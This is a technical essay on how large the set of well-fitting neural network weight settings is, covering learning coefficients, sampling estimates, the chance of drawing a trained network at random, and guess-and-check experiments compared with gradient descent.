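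The proof uses new coordinates u in which the loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2p₁)···uₙ^(2pₙ). Such coordinates always exist, by a theorem of the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor proportional to |u₁|^(q₁)···|uₙ|^(qₙ). Each coordinate that appears in the loss has the ratio (q + 1)/(2p). The smallest ratio is λ, and the number of coordinates that share it is m. The cross needs no change of coordinates, because a²b² is already such a product, with both ratios equal to 1/2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example w₁²w₂⁴. Its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4, m is 1, and there is no logarithm.

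λ can also be defined without the new coordinates. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) integrates the loss raised to a power z over the region and defines −λ as the largest z at which the integral, as a function of z, blows up. For the cross on [−1, 1]², the integral is 4/(2z + 1)². It blows up at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the square in the denominator shows that m = 2.

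A loss can have several kinds of solution, each with its own local λ. As *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains, the smallest local λ is the λ for the whole region, and if several solutions share that value, the largest multiplicity among them is the region's multiplicity. For example, the loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ has one weight and two solutions. Near w = −1, λ is 1/2 and the band has width √ε/2. Near w = 1, λ is 1/4 and the width is about 1.4·ε^(1/4). The part of the band near w = 1 is about 28 times as wide as the other part at ε = 10⁻⁴, and about 280 times as wide at ε = 10⁻⁸. So at a sufficiently strict tolerance, nearly all of the band lies near the solutions with the lowest λ. A particular kind of solution could fill most of the low-loss set in this way, as the volume hypothesis requires, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that those solutions generalize.

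### The cost of a stricter tolerance in bits

On a logarithmic scale, each halving of ε makes the target about λ bits smaller once ε is small. The table gives the size of three targets in the box with R = 8.

| Loss tolerance ε | Point a = b = 1 | Curve ab = 1 | Cross ab = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 19.6 bits | 10.6 bits | 9.4 bits |
| 10⁻⁸ | 32.9 bits | 17.2 bits | 15.4 bits |
| 10⁻¹² | 46.2 bits | 23.9 bits | 21.7 bits |

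Dividing ε by 10,000, which is 13.3 halvings, shrinks the near-solution set by 13.3 bits for the point and 6.6 bits for the curve. For the cross, the first such division shrinks the set by 6.1 bits and the second by 6.2, because the logarithm reduces the shrinkage by an amount that gradually gets smaller.

If the solutions fill an open region, as they do for the classifier that is correct whenever ab > 0, the volume levels off at a positive value as the tolerance tightens. In that case λ is effectively zero.

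### What survives a change of measure

Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near a solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume of the band is therefore between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε) at every small ε, so the exponent stays the same. The same argument applies to replacing Lebesgue measure with a distribution whose density near the solutions is positive and bounded. For example, a bell curve and a uniform distribution on a box give the same λ if both cover the same solutions.

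By this argument, the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used against curvature and volume does not change λ. Lau and colleagues note that it can change V(ε) at any value of ε. In the two-weight model, widening the box from R = 8 to R = 16 makes the curve's band 1.6 bits smaller at every small tolerance, but each halving of ε still makes it half a bit smaller. In a network with a billion weights, doubling the width of the box makes the set about a billion bits smaller, which for a λ of 500 is as much as halving ε two million times. So λ, which survives the change of measure, can account for only a tiny part of the set's size in bits.

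Densities that vanish at the solutions change the exponent λ. With the loss w², a uniform density gives λ = 1/2, but a density proportional to |w| gives λ = 1. The Jeffreys prior, which comes from measuring distances between functions, can vanish at the solutions.

A change of variables that flattens out at a solution has the same effect. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1 and the output w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, with λ = 1/2, and at w = 0 it computes f₂, with λ = 1/16. If the two functions are a distance of 1 apart, the model computes the lookup table to within a squared error of 10⁻⁴ on 56 percent of the interval, but computes the simple function that accurately on only 0.13 percent. Using v = w⁸ as the weight instead would give both functions a λ of 1/2. A low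 λ therefore means that a solution is easy to specify in this particular model, but it doesn't imply that the function is simple in any other sense.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Researchers can compute λ exactly for a few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this in a bounded number of steps for any polynomial loss in two weights. For large networks, researchers estimate λ from random samples near a trained solution w*.

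The idea is to draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−t·L), where L is the loss in excess of the loss at w* and t is a positive number. If V(ε) = c·ε^λ, the volume at losses very close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the sampled losses have a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)·e^(−tε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. Multiplying the average excess loss by t therefore gives λ:

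estimate of λ = t · (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

Lau and colleagues set t = Nβ, where N is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln N, a value that Watanabe derived. They draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starting from w*. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, adds Gaussian noise and pulls the weights back towards w* with strength γ. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of the steps and averaged the losses over the rest. Taking too few steps, or steps that are too small, makes the estimates too low, and steps that are too large can make the sampler diverge.

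*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) uses the samples differently, estimating λ as the slope of the average total loss plotted against 1/β. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) describes a method based on the variance of the loss and proposes a third estimator, which had lower bias and variance in the paper's tests on small models.

Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, are the best test of the sampling method because a formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their exact λ. The two-weight model is the smallest such network. Lau and colleagues compared estimates with exact values for 545 random networks of about a thousand to 100 million weights, and the two agreed closely at all sizes. They then estimated λ for ResNet18, an image classifier, while varying how they trained it on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and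 more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. Nobody knows the true λ of such a network, so these results support using the estimates to compare similar training runs more than they support the accuracy of each estimate.

λ is even harder to determine for large language models. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated it for the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The table compares their estimates with some exact values.

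| Model | n/2 | λ | Source of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight model, target slope 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Exact |
| Mixture of two bell curves, fitted to data from one | 1.5 | 0.75 | Exact, cited by Takio and Suzuki |
| Ten 100 × 100 matrices, invertible target | 50,000 | 5,000 | Exact |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 7 million | Hundreds | Sampling, Urdshals and colleagues |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.45 billion | Hundreds | Sampling, Urdshals and colleagues |

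If the Pythia estimates were accurate, halving the tolerance would shrink the largest model's near-solution set by a few hundred bits, compared with 3.45 billion bits if the loss were shaped like a bowl. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list these figures under "unrealistic values for large networks". Over much of training, the estimates still had a nearly linear relationship with how coarsely a model's weights could be rounded, so they probably measure something real, but this doesn't show that they equal λ.

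The sampler's settings give two reasons to doubt the estimates. Watanabe's β didn't give stable results, so Urdshals and colleagues used Nβ = 30. By the formula above, an estimate of 100 then means that the sampled networks had a loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one. For a language model, this means that the probability of the correct next token fell to about 1/27 of its former value, as a geometric average. That is a very loose tolerance for estimating a limit as ε goes to zero.

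The other reason is the pull towards w*, which they set to γ = 300. Its effect on a quadratic bowl is easy to calculate. Each direction should add ½ to λ, but with the pull, a direction of curvature h adds only

½ · Nβh / (Nβh + γ).

At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 adds 0.25 to the estimate of λ, and one with a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.005. An ordinary bowl has a true λ of n/2, but if it had billions of very shallow directions, its estimate could also be in the hundreds. The low estimates therefore don't by themselves show that the solution set is singular. The sampling runs were also short, at 100 or 200 steps per chain, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 in the tests on linear networks.

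### Choosing the tolerance

Since the size of the target depends on ε, a claim that it is small needs a reason for the ε behind it. The amount of data provides one. Urdshals and colleagues imagine a sender who transmits a dataset by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. Specifying the model to within ε takes about λ·ln(1/ε) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), because smaller regions need longer descriptions. Using a slightly wrong model wastes up to ε nats on each of the N examples. The total excess is therefore about

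λ·ln(1/ε) + N·ε,

which is smallest at ε = λ/N. A looser tolerance wastes too much on the data, while a stricter one pays to distinguish between models that the data can't tell apart. At the best tolerance, the leading cost of the description is λ·ln N.

This rule also accounts for noise. Suppose N examples all have input 1 and outputs equal to 1 plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A slope error of δ raises the loss by δ²/(2σ²) nats per example. Setting this equal to λ/N, with λ = 1/2, gives δ = σ/√N, the usual standard error of an average. The tolerance of 0.01 in the two-weight model therefore suits 10,000 examples with σ = 1, or 100 examples with σ = 0.1.

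Numerical precision limits how small ε can be before the smooth formula for V(ε) stops describing the available weight settings. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a slope stored in this format must be exactly 1 if the allowed slope error is much below 0.01. In 32-bit precision the gap is about 10⁻⁷. Because ε scales as the square of the slope error, the formula then works down to an ε of about 10⁻¹⁴.

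One can also set ε to the loss that a training run reached, which gives Yudkowsky's optimization power. This choice is useful for asking how much a particular run achieved. The λ/N rule is better for asking how precisely the data determine the weights, and the two tolerances may differ greatly.

### Does the limit describe realistic tolerances?

Watanabe's law is a theorem about the limit ε → 0, and singular learning theory, which builds on it, applies it to learning from a growing number of examples, N. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the mathematics but doubts that real networks are anywhere near the limit. One problem is that the theory holds the number of weights, n, fixed while N grows, and in the worst case the approximation becomes reliable only when N is exponentially large in some power of n.

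The post also objects that singularities must be exact, because a small mismatch between the model and the data can turn a singular solution into an ordinary quadratic minimum at the smallest scales. For example, with one weight and the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the quadratic term dominates as ε → 0, so λ is 1/2. But at ε = 10⁻⁴ the quartic term is much larger and the volume shrinks with an exponent of about 0.26, so the true λ is misleading at that tolerance. The exponent gets close to 1/2 only when ε is far below 10⁻⁶.

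Two worked cases in the post suggest that this happens in realistic problems. In one, a network learns modular addition, and a calculation that treats its neurons as random draws from a common distribution predicts its behavior well. The main contribution to the volume doesn't come from near any singularity. The coefficient is the value of an integral, and there is no reason for it to be rational, whereas λ must be. In the other case, a weight matrix is approximated by a product of two thinner ones. The exact theory works if some of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, are zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, most of them fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5. As ε decreases, more of them become large enough to matter, so the exponent keeps changing.

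Critics add that the limit of unlimited data is an odd way to study networks with more weights than examples. They suspect that terms the theory treats as minor corrections already favor simple functions at much smaller N. They also point out that if a solution only has to match the labels to a fixed precision, the solutions fill a region of positive volume, and it is unclear what λ should measure.

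Defenders reply that physicists and statisticians routinely use such expansions at finite sizes, and that experiments are needed to find out where they hold. They also say the theory is not only about infinite data. Its main results concern the gap between the loss on a finite sample and the average loss over all possible data, and Watanabe's textbooks contain examples where the effects appear at moderate N. The critics answer that one can also estimate the neglected terms or solve special cases exactly, and the two cases above are attempts to do so.

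*The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, by Watanabe and Amari, studies a model whose output is a weight a times a vector b of J weights, when the truth lies close to a singularity but not exactly on it. The distance to the singularity shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the data can never clearly resolve it. The expected error on new data is a coefficient divided by 2N. The coefficient is 1 when the truth lies exactly on the singularity and approaches J, the value for an ordinary model, as the truth moves away. It stayed below J at every distance when J was 4 or more, but rose above J at some distances when J was 2 or 3, so a nearby singularity can also make learning slightly worse.

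This result shows that singularities can matter without being exact. It also supports the critics, because the coefficient changes continuously with distance and so can't be the λ of the limit. The post praises the experiments that use sampled estimates of λ, and objects mainly to treating them as evidence of singularities. I think such an estimate is best read as a slope at one tolerance, which is the number of extra bits needed to halve ε from there. Urdshals and colleagues come close to this view when they cite a proof that the sampling temperature acts as a "resolution dial" on the loss landscape.

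Read this way, the slope is useful even if the limit can't be reached, but a single value of it can't give the size of a target. The total number of bits is the sum of the bits added by each halving of the tolerance, starting from a loose value. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², tightening ε from 1 to 10⁻⁴ adds 3.4 bits, whereas the limiting exponent of 1/2 would give 6.6. A network's slope could change far more than the slope in this example does between the loss of an untrained network and the loss at which training stops.

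## The chance of drawing a trained network from the initialization distribution

Before the first training step, a program draws the network's weights from the initialization distribution. The engineer already chose this distribution when setting up the run, whereas measuring a set as a share of a box requires someone to decide where the box's edges go. Under the initialization distribution, the size of a set is the probability that an untrained network lies in it. If that probability is 2^-B, the set is B bits small, and it takes about 2^B random draws to hit it.

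Most initializations draw each weight independently, either from a Gaussian distribution centered at zero or uniformly from the interval between −R and R. In both cases, engineers usually choose a smaller spread for units with more inputs, so that signals stay a similar size as they pass through the network.

A uniform initialization is again Lebesgue measure in a box, so everything outside the box has probability zero, but training can move weights out of the box. Suppose a network with a million weights works only when one particular weight exceeds R, the box's upper bound. The set of working networks then has probability zero, which is infinitely many bits, even though gradient descent reached it from a starting point inside the box.

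A bell curve gives every weight setting a nonzero density, but the density falls quickly with distance from zero. Let |θ| be the distance of a weight setting θ from zero and σ the standard deviation of the bell curve. The density at θ is exp(−|θ|²/2σ²) times the density at zero, a reduction of 0.72·|θ|²/σ² bits. If training doubles the typical size of the weights, this reduction grows from about 0.7 to 2.9 bits per weight. For a network with a billion weights, the probability of drawing from the low-loss set is then about 2.2 billion bits lower, even if the set keeps the same shape and volume.

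Many programs initialize biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, to exactly zero instead of drawing them at random. The initialization distribution then includes only weight settings with zero biases, so any region that requires a nonzero bias has probability zero. To get a useful answer, one has to give the biases a spread that the training run never used.

The initialization distribution describes only where training starts. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with small steps approaches the curve ab = 1 from almost every starting point, even when it is unlikely to start in the band.

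### How the spread changes the two-weight model

Suppose a and b come from independent bell curves with standard deviation σ. For a fixed a, the slope z = ab follows a bell curve with standard deviation |a|σ. Averaging these curves over all values of a gives the density of the slope,

p(z) = K₀(|z|/σ²) / (πσ²),

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, a standard function that grows logarithmically near zero and falls off roughly as e^(−x) for large x. The band has a width of 0.02, so its probability is about 0.02·p(1) as long as the density barely changes across it. At σ = 1, K₀(1) is 0.421 and p(1) is 0.134, so the probability is about 2.7 × 10⁻³. At σ = 0.1, K₀(100) is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and the density falls by a factor of about seven from one edge of the band to the other, so one has to integrate. The result is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

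| σ | Probability of the band | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 147.7 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 40.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.8 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.7 |
| 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.4 |

The target's probability is largest when σ is about 1.3. Above that, each tenfold increase in σ lowers the probability by about 6 bits, much as a larger box does. Making σ too small reduces it far more, because even at the solutions closest to the origin, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the density is only e^(−1/σ²) times its value at the origin. At σ = 0.1, this factor accounts for 144 of the 148 bits.

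The shape of the distribution also matters. PyTorch, a neural network library, by default draws weights uniformly from a range inversely proportional to the square root of a unit's number of inputs. With one input per unit, the range is −1 to 1. The band touches only two corners of the box of possible weights, so its probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15.3 bits. A bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.58, gives 10.6 bits. Raising the target slope from 1 to 1.02 makes the probability zero under the uniform distribution but hardly changes it under the bell curve.

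None of this affects the classifier version of the model, because its correctness depends only on the sign of ab, whereas regression also requires ab to have a particular size. The classifier is correct whenever ab > 0, which has probability 1/2 (1 bit) at every σ.

### Measuring the region around a trained network

Nobody can do the integral by hand for a network with millions of weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose estimate it for a region around one trained network, called the anchor. They choose a function of the weights that is small at the anchor, and a cutoff for that function. The region is the star-shaped set of points that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line along which the function stays below the cutoff.

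They consider two costs, which define different target regions. One is the loss on a dataset with known answers, so the region is the star-shaped part of a tolerance band. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a network's output probabilities differ from the anchor's. It is averaged over a set of inputs, is zero at the anchor, and doesn't require known answers. A classifier that makes as many mistakes as the anchor, but on different images, meets the condition on loss but not the one on KL divergence. If training in the two-weight model stops at a slope of 1.008, the low-loss region still contains slopes from 0.99 to 1.01, but the region of similar behavior, with the same tolerance on the slope, runs from 0.998 to 1.018.

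Scherlis and Belrose use the KL region in their experiments because it is more compact and a star shape describes it better. They expect it to be a good proxy for the low-loss region. But their result is the chance of drawing a network that behaves like one particular trained network. The chance of drawing any network with an equally low loss could be far higher.

The estimate begins like that of Huang and colleagues, with an average of rⁿ over random directions u, where a binary search finds the distance r to the edge of the region. To explain why the result is far too low, Scherlis and Belrose consider an ellipsoid with half-widths R₁ to Rₙ. In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every axis, and the squares of these components average 1/n. The distance to the surface therefore satisfies

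1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ² ≈ average of 1/Rᵢ².

The short axes dominate this average, so nearly every direction gives the same short distance r. The true volume depends on the product of the half-widths, and so on their geometric mean, which is larger than r. For example, if half the axes have half-width 1 and the other half have half-width 10, r is about 1.41 in nearly every direction, while the geometric mean is 3.16. With a million weights, the volume estimated from sampled directions is about 352,000 orders of magnitude too low. Averaging over all directions would still give exactly the right volume, but only because it includes directions too rare for anyone to ever sample.

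The estimated probability is unlikely to be far too high. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative estimate whose average is correct exceeds the true value by a factor of k with probability at most 1/k, so the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In practice, the estimated probability is a lower bound, and the number of bits computed from it is an upper bound.

To reduce the error, Scherlis and Belrose use importance sampling, which favors the directions that contribute most and then corrects for the bias. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P to get v = Pu, measure r along v and divide rⁿ by |v|ⁿ. The average stays correct because P has determinant 1 and so preserves volume. In the ellipsoid above, the best P stretches the long axes by √10 and shrinks the short ones by the same factor, so every sampled direction gives exactly the right volume.

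For a real network, one has to guess which directions are long. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, provides this information but is too large to compute for most networks. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which gives a rough idea of the curvature along that weight's axis. Because overestimates are unlikely, one can try several matrices and keep the largest volume estimate. On a network with 4,810 weights trained on handwritten digits, the full Hessian did barely better than using no matrix, while its diagonal and Adam's averages did much better. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suspect that the flattest directions at the anchor aren't quite aligned with the longest directions of the region.

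The last step replaces plain volume, which can be infinite, with the initialization distribution. Along each direction, one adds up the density ρ of the bell curve instead of just recording where the region ends:

probability = Aₙ · average over directions of ∫₀^r ρ(θ* + t·u) · t^(n−1) dt,

where θ* is the anchor and Aₙ is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With importance sampling, the integral runs along v and one again divides by |v|ⁿ. The bell curve is centered at zero, where initialization centers it, rather than at the anchor.

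### Estimates for language models and image classifiers

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, from its initialization distribution. A draw counted if its outputs were within 0.01 nats of the trained model's on held-out text. Their estimate was about one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), equivalent to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight.

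The 39 bits per weight reflect both the weights' distance from the center of the bell curve and the narrowness of the region, so they don't imply that each weight matters to 39 binary digits. If the trained weights were typically seven times as large as the initial ones, for example, distance alone would account for 35 bits per weight. The figure is also only an upper bound, but guess and check would be hopeless for this target even if the true number were a thousand times smaller.

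Comparisons between networks avoid some of these problems. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, with 3.4 million weights each on CIFAR-10. They poisoned one by rewarding wrong answers, as Huang and colleagues had done. The poisoned network generalized worse, and its region was smaller whether or not they used importance sampling to estimate it. They measured the regions on held-out images rather than the poisoned ones. The poisoned network's region was also smaller when measured on clean training images, on which the two networks behave indistinguishably. So the method can detect that something is wrong with a network without the inputs on which it misbehaves.

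For much of the run, the poisoned network had the larger region, probably because the poison slowed its learning. Its region became smaller than the clean network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its loss on validation images began to diverge. For Pythia 31M, the probability dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly for the rest of training. A small region can therefore mean that a network has learned a lot or that it has overfitted, and telling which requires comparing networks at similar training loss.

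Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff ε. For Pythia 31M, the probability fell roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would for an ordinary quadratic bowl. ConvNeXt behaved similarly for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. This seems to contradict the learning coefficients in the hundreds that Urdshals and colleagues estimated for other Pythia models. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the bell curve may smoothly cut off the flat directions.

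A third possibility is that the method would give n/2 in either case, so the sampled slope is weak evidence about the true one. Suppose that only k of the n directions are curved and the loss is flat in the others. The true probability then falls as ε^(k/2). But a random direction always has some component along the curved axes, so the loss still rises quadratically and r is proportional to √ε. Each sampled rⁿ therefore scales as ε^(n/2), as does the average, unless r is large enough for the bell curve's decay to limit its contribution.

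The method fails at extreme cutoffs. At 10 nats and above, importance sampling with Adam's averages gave smaller estimates than the plain method for Pythia 31M. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the poisoned ConvNeXt's estimate dropped abruptly because the binary search reached the limits of floating-point precision. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close any of the estimates are to the true values, and suggest a slower sampling method as a check.

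In a follow-up post, EleutherAI applied the method to random networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales, using 100 random seeds for each configuration. The team expected larger weights and more layers to produce more complex functions with smaller regions, but did not find this. They then trained networks on modular addition and found that the size of the region did not predict learning behavior well. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had regions of similar size, yet more of the GELU networks grokked, meaning that they suddenly generalized long after fitting the training data.

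### From local regions to the volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that solutions which generalize fill most of the low-loss set, so a typical solution generalizes. If this is true, gradient descent only has to reach low loss, without too strong a bias toward bad solutions, to find a good one.

Scherlis and Belrose separate the contributions of size and search. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, for example one that generalizes and one that doesn't, and let μ₀ be the initialization distribution. Then

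log[ P(A) / P(B) ] = log[ μ₀(A) / μ₀(B) ] + log[ D(A) / D(B) ],

where P(A) is the chance that training ends in A, and D(A) = P(A)/μ₀(A) is the factor by which training has raised that chance. At the first step, D is 1 for both regions. One version of the volume hypothesis is that the first term on the right is still larger than the second when training ends. If A is 1,000 bits larger than B, for instance, the search would have to favor B by a factor of 2^1000 to find both equally often.

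A much stronger claim is that training samples weights exactly as Bayesian inference would, with the initialization distribution as the prior. Scherlis and Belrose consider this likely false, because it fails even in a quadratic bowl. Gradient descent shrinks the spread of its starting points by e^(−ht) in a direction of curvature h after time t. At t = 1, the spread is about 8,100 times narrower in a direction with h = 10 than in one with h = 1. Under a Bayesian posterior with a broad prior, it would be only 3.2 times narrower. They find it more plausible that the Bayesian proportions hold between whole basins than within each one.

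The poisoning experiments support the first term in the equation for two particular networks. Guess and check directly measures the fraction of the whole low-loss set that generalizes, because every draw that fits the data is a fair sample from that set.

### Guess and check as a test

Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 ICLR paper. They used guess and check to find networks with perfect training accuracy, and reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. It had to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and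 32 examples. Fitting the training examples did not guarantee that the random solutions would generalize, because the same network could also fit them while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

The training sets were so small because guess and check takes so many attempts. A classifier that flips a coin for each of N examples gets them all right with probability 2^(−N), so 16 examples take about 65,000 attempts and 32 take about 4 billion. Real networks can do better or worse than the coin, but if we call a target with probability 2^(−k) "k bits small", guess and check can only reach targets a few tens of bits small. The target for Pythia 31M is an estimated 1.2 billion bits small, far beyond the reach of this method.

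Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD only among fitting networks with similar normalized loss. They normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss because a network that classifies everything correctly can lower its cross-entropy loss further just by scaling up its weights. Without grouping by loss, they note, SGD would do "much much better", because most of the random solutions have higher losses. The grouping therefore removes part of the difference between gradient descent and random drawing. The comparison tests whether SGD has any further advantage at a given loss, but the volume hypothesis is about the typical solution.

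Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to the initialization. For each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With Kaiming initialization, a standard scheme that adjusts the spread of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3 percent, while guess and check stayed about the same.

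In a ReLU network like theirs, multiplying a layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which one is largest, so the chance of fitting the labels is the same at every scale, as it is for the two-weight classifier. Scale does affect SGD, however. Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every example is classified correctly. The gradients are then tiny too, and training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the examples. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random solutions with a version of SGD that stopped early.

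Peleg and Hein also started SGD from solutions they had found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training data, yet further training improved nearly all of them on test images. The solutions that SGD reaches with a proper initialization must therefore be a small part of the set of solutions that fit the training data. Random solutions still got 82.8 percent right in a task where chance accuracy is 50 percent. The typical solution in this experiment generalizes, but it makes four to five times as many errors as the solutions that SGD finds.

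The other dispute was about width, the number of units per layer. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks generalized better under guess and check, which would mean that good solutions take up a larger share of the set as networks widen. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to the normalization. Dividing a network's output by the norms of its layers' weights corrects for scale only crudely, and the correction isn't comparable across widths. They instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input. Among networks with similar loss under this normalization, test accuracy fell as width increased.

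Because the choice of normalization can reverse the result, the averages over all fitting networks are more informative. As width increased, the average test accuracy of guess and check and its chance of fitting the data changed little, while SGD improved. With more layers, random solutions became rarer and generalized worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that, at least for training sets this small, width helps because of SGD and depth hurts because of the architecture.

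### What theory predicts for width and depth

Matrix factorization is simple enough that one can prove results about guess and check. The network is a product of weight matrices, sometimes with nonlinear functions in between, and it has to recover a target matrix from a limited number of measurements. In this setting, guess and check provably generalizes worse as width grows and better as depth grows, whereas Peleg and Hein observed that it generalizes worse as depth grows.

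In the linear case, each entry of the product of two random matrices with a large inner width is a sum of many independent terms. After rescaling, the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. Conditioning on the measured entries then gives no information about the others, so a random solution that fits the measured entries predicts the rest no better than guessing. Gradient descent from small initial weights can do better because it tends towards low-rank products, meaning matrices built from few independent patterns.

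Depth, by contrast, makes a random network close to rank one after rescaling, because in a product of many random matrices of fixed size, the largest singular value grows exponentially faster than the rest. If the target also has rank one, random deep networks already have nearly the right structure. The depth result also requires that the chance of fitting the data not shrink to zero as layers are added. This holds if we rescale each product to the same norm as the target. The product's direction stays random, so the chance of coming within a fixed distance of the target, and hence of fitting the measurements to a fixed tolerance, stays above some positive number however deep the network is.

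That conclusion depends on the rescaling. In the smallest case, each matrix is a single number. Rescaling the product to size 1 then gives 1 or −1, so half of all draws fit a target of 1 at any depth. Without rescaling, a product of many numbers drawn with standard deviation 1 tends towards zero, and each additional factor eventually multiplies the chance of landing in our band by about 0.79. With a standard deviation of about 1.9, the chance falls only as one over the square root of the depth. Real image classifiers have neither a rank-one target nor this rescaling, so the conclusion does not contradict Peleg and Hein's experiments.

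Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a more general result in *Deep lifts*. They draw the weights of a ReLU network of width W and depth D uniformly between −M and M, and condition on the network fitting all N noiseless training examples to within a tolerance τ. If a small network of width w and depth d matches the true function to within τ/2 everywhere, then with high probability the random network errs by more than τ on at most a fraction w·d·W·D/N of new inputs, up to logarithmic factors and constants.

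The proof compares the volume of bad networks that fit the training data with the volume of good ones. A network that errs on a fraction t of inputs fits N independent examples with probability at most (1 − t)^N, which is less than e^(−tN). Each additional example therefore shrinks the set of bad networks that still fit by at least 1.44·t bits on average. The set of good networks doesn't shrink in this way, because it includes networks that contain a copy of the small network. The copy uses w units in each layer, and the remaining units have negative biases that keep their outputs at zero. The weights leading out of these silent units can take any value in the box, so they don't reduce the volume of good networks.

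An exact copy would still have zero volume, since the w reserved units need particular weights. Earlier proofs avoided this by allowing only a finite list of values for each weight. Madhow and Wang instead let each reserved weight vary over a short interval and require the small network to be stable, meaning that small changes to its weights barely affect its output. This restricts the ranges of about w·W·D of the roughly W²·D weights. If a set of fitting networks is at most B bits small, bad networks are a negligible part of it once 1.44·t·N is well above B.

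The general bound can require more examples than the large network has weights. Suppose a small network with 10 units in each of 3 layers sits inside a large one with 100 units in each of 3 layers, with one input between −1 and 1, one output, M = 1 and τ = 0.01. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound is only 1, the bound becomes informative at around 180,000 examples, but the large network has only 20,500 weights. The ratio of examples to weights falls as the large network's width W grows, because the number of restricted weights grows in proportion to W and the total grows as W². The guarantee still gets weaker as W grows, so the theorem limits how much extra width can hurt but doesn't show that it helps.

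Their results extend to wrong labels. If m of the N labels are corrupted and the random network must fit them all, the bound on the error gains a term proportional to W·m/N. A typical solution can memorize some wrong labels and still be right on most other inputs. Madhow and Wang stress that drawing uniformly from the networks that fit the data is not a realistic way to train. They do it to isolate what the architecture contributes.

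### Moving the center of the bell curve

Practical training often starts from an already trained network. The initialization distribution for this second stage could be a narrow Gaussian around the existing weights, which can greatly change the probability of drawing a network in the same target set. In the two-weight model, a Gaussian with σ = 0.01 centered at zero gives the band a probability of about 2^−14,300 (14,300 bits). If the same Gaussian is centered at (1, 1), about half of all draws land in the band (0.94 bits).

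Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models and measured how often the noise improved performance on a task by at least a chosen margin. This fraction rose steadily as model size increased from half a billion to 32 billion weights. Random guessing quickly found good perturbations in the largest models, but they were rare enough in the smaller ones to require a proper search.

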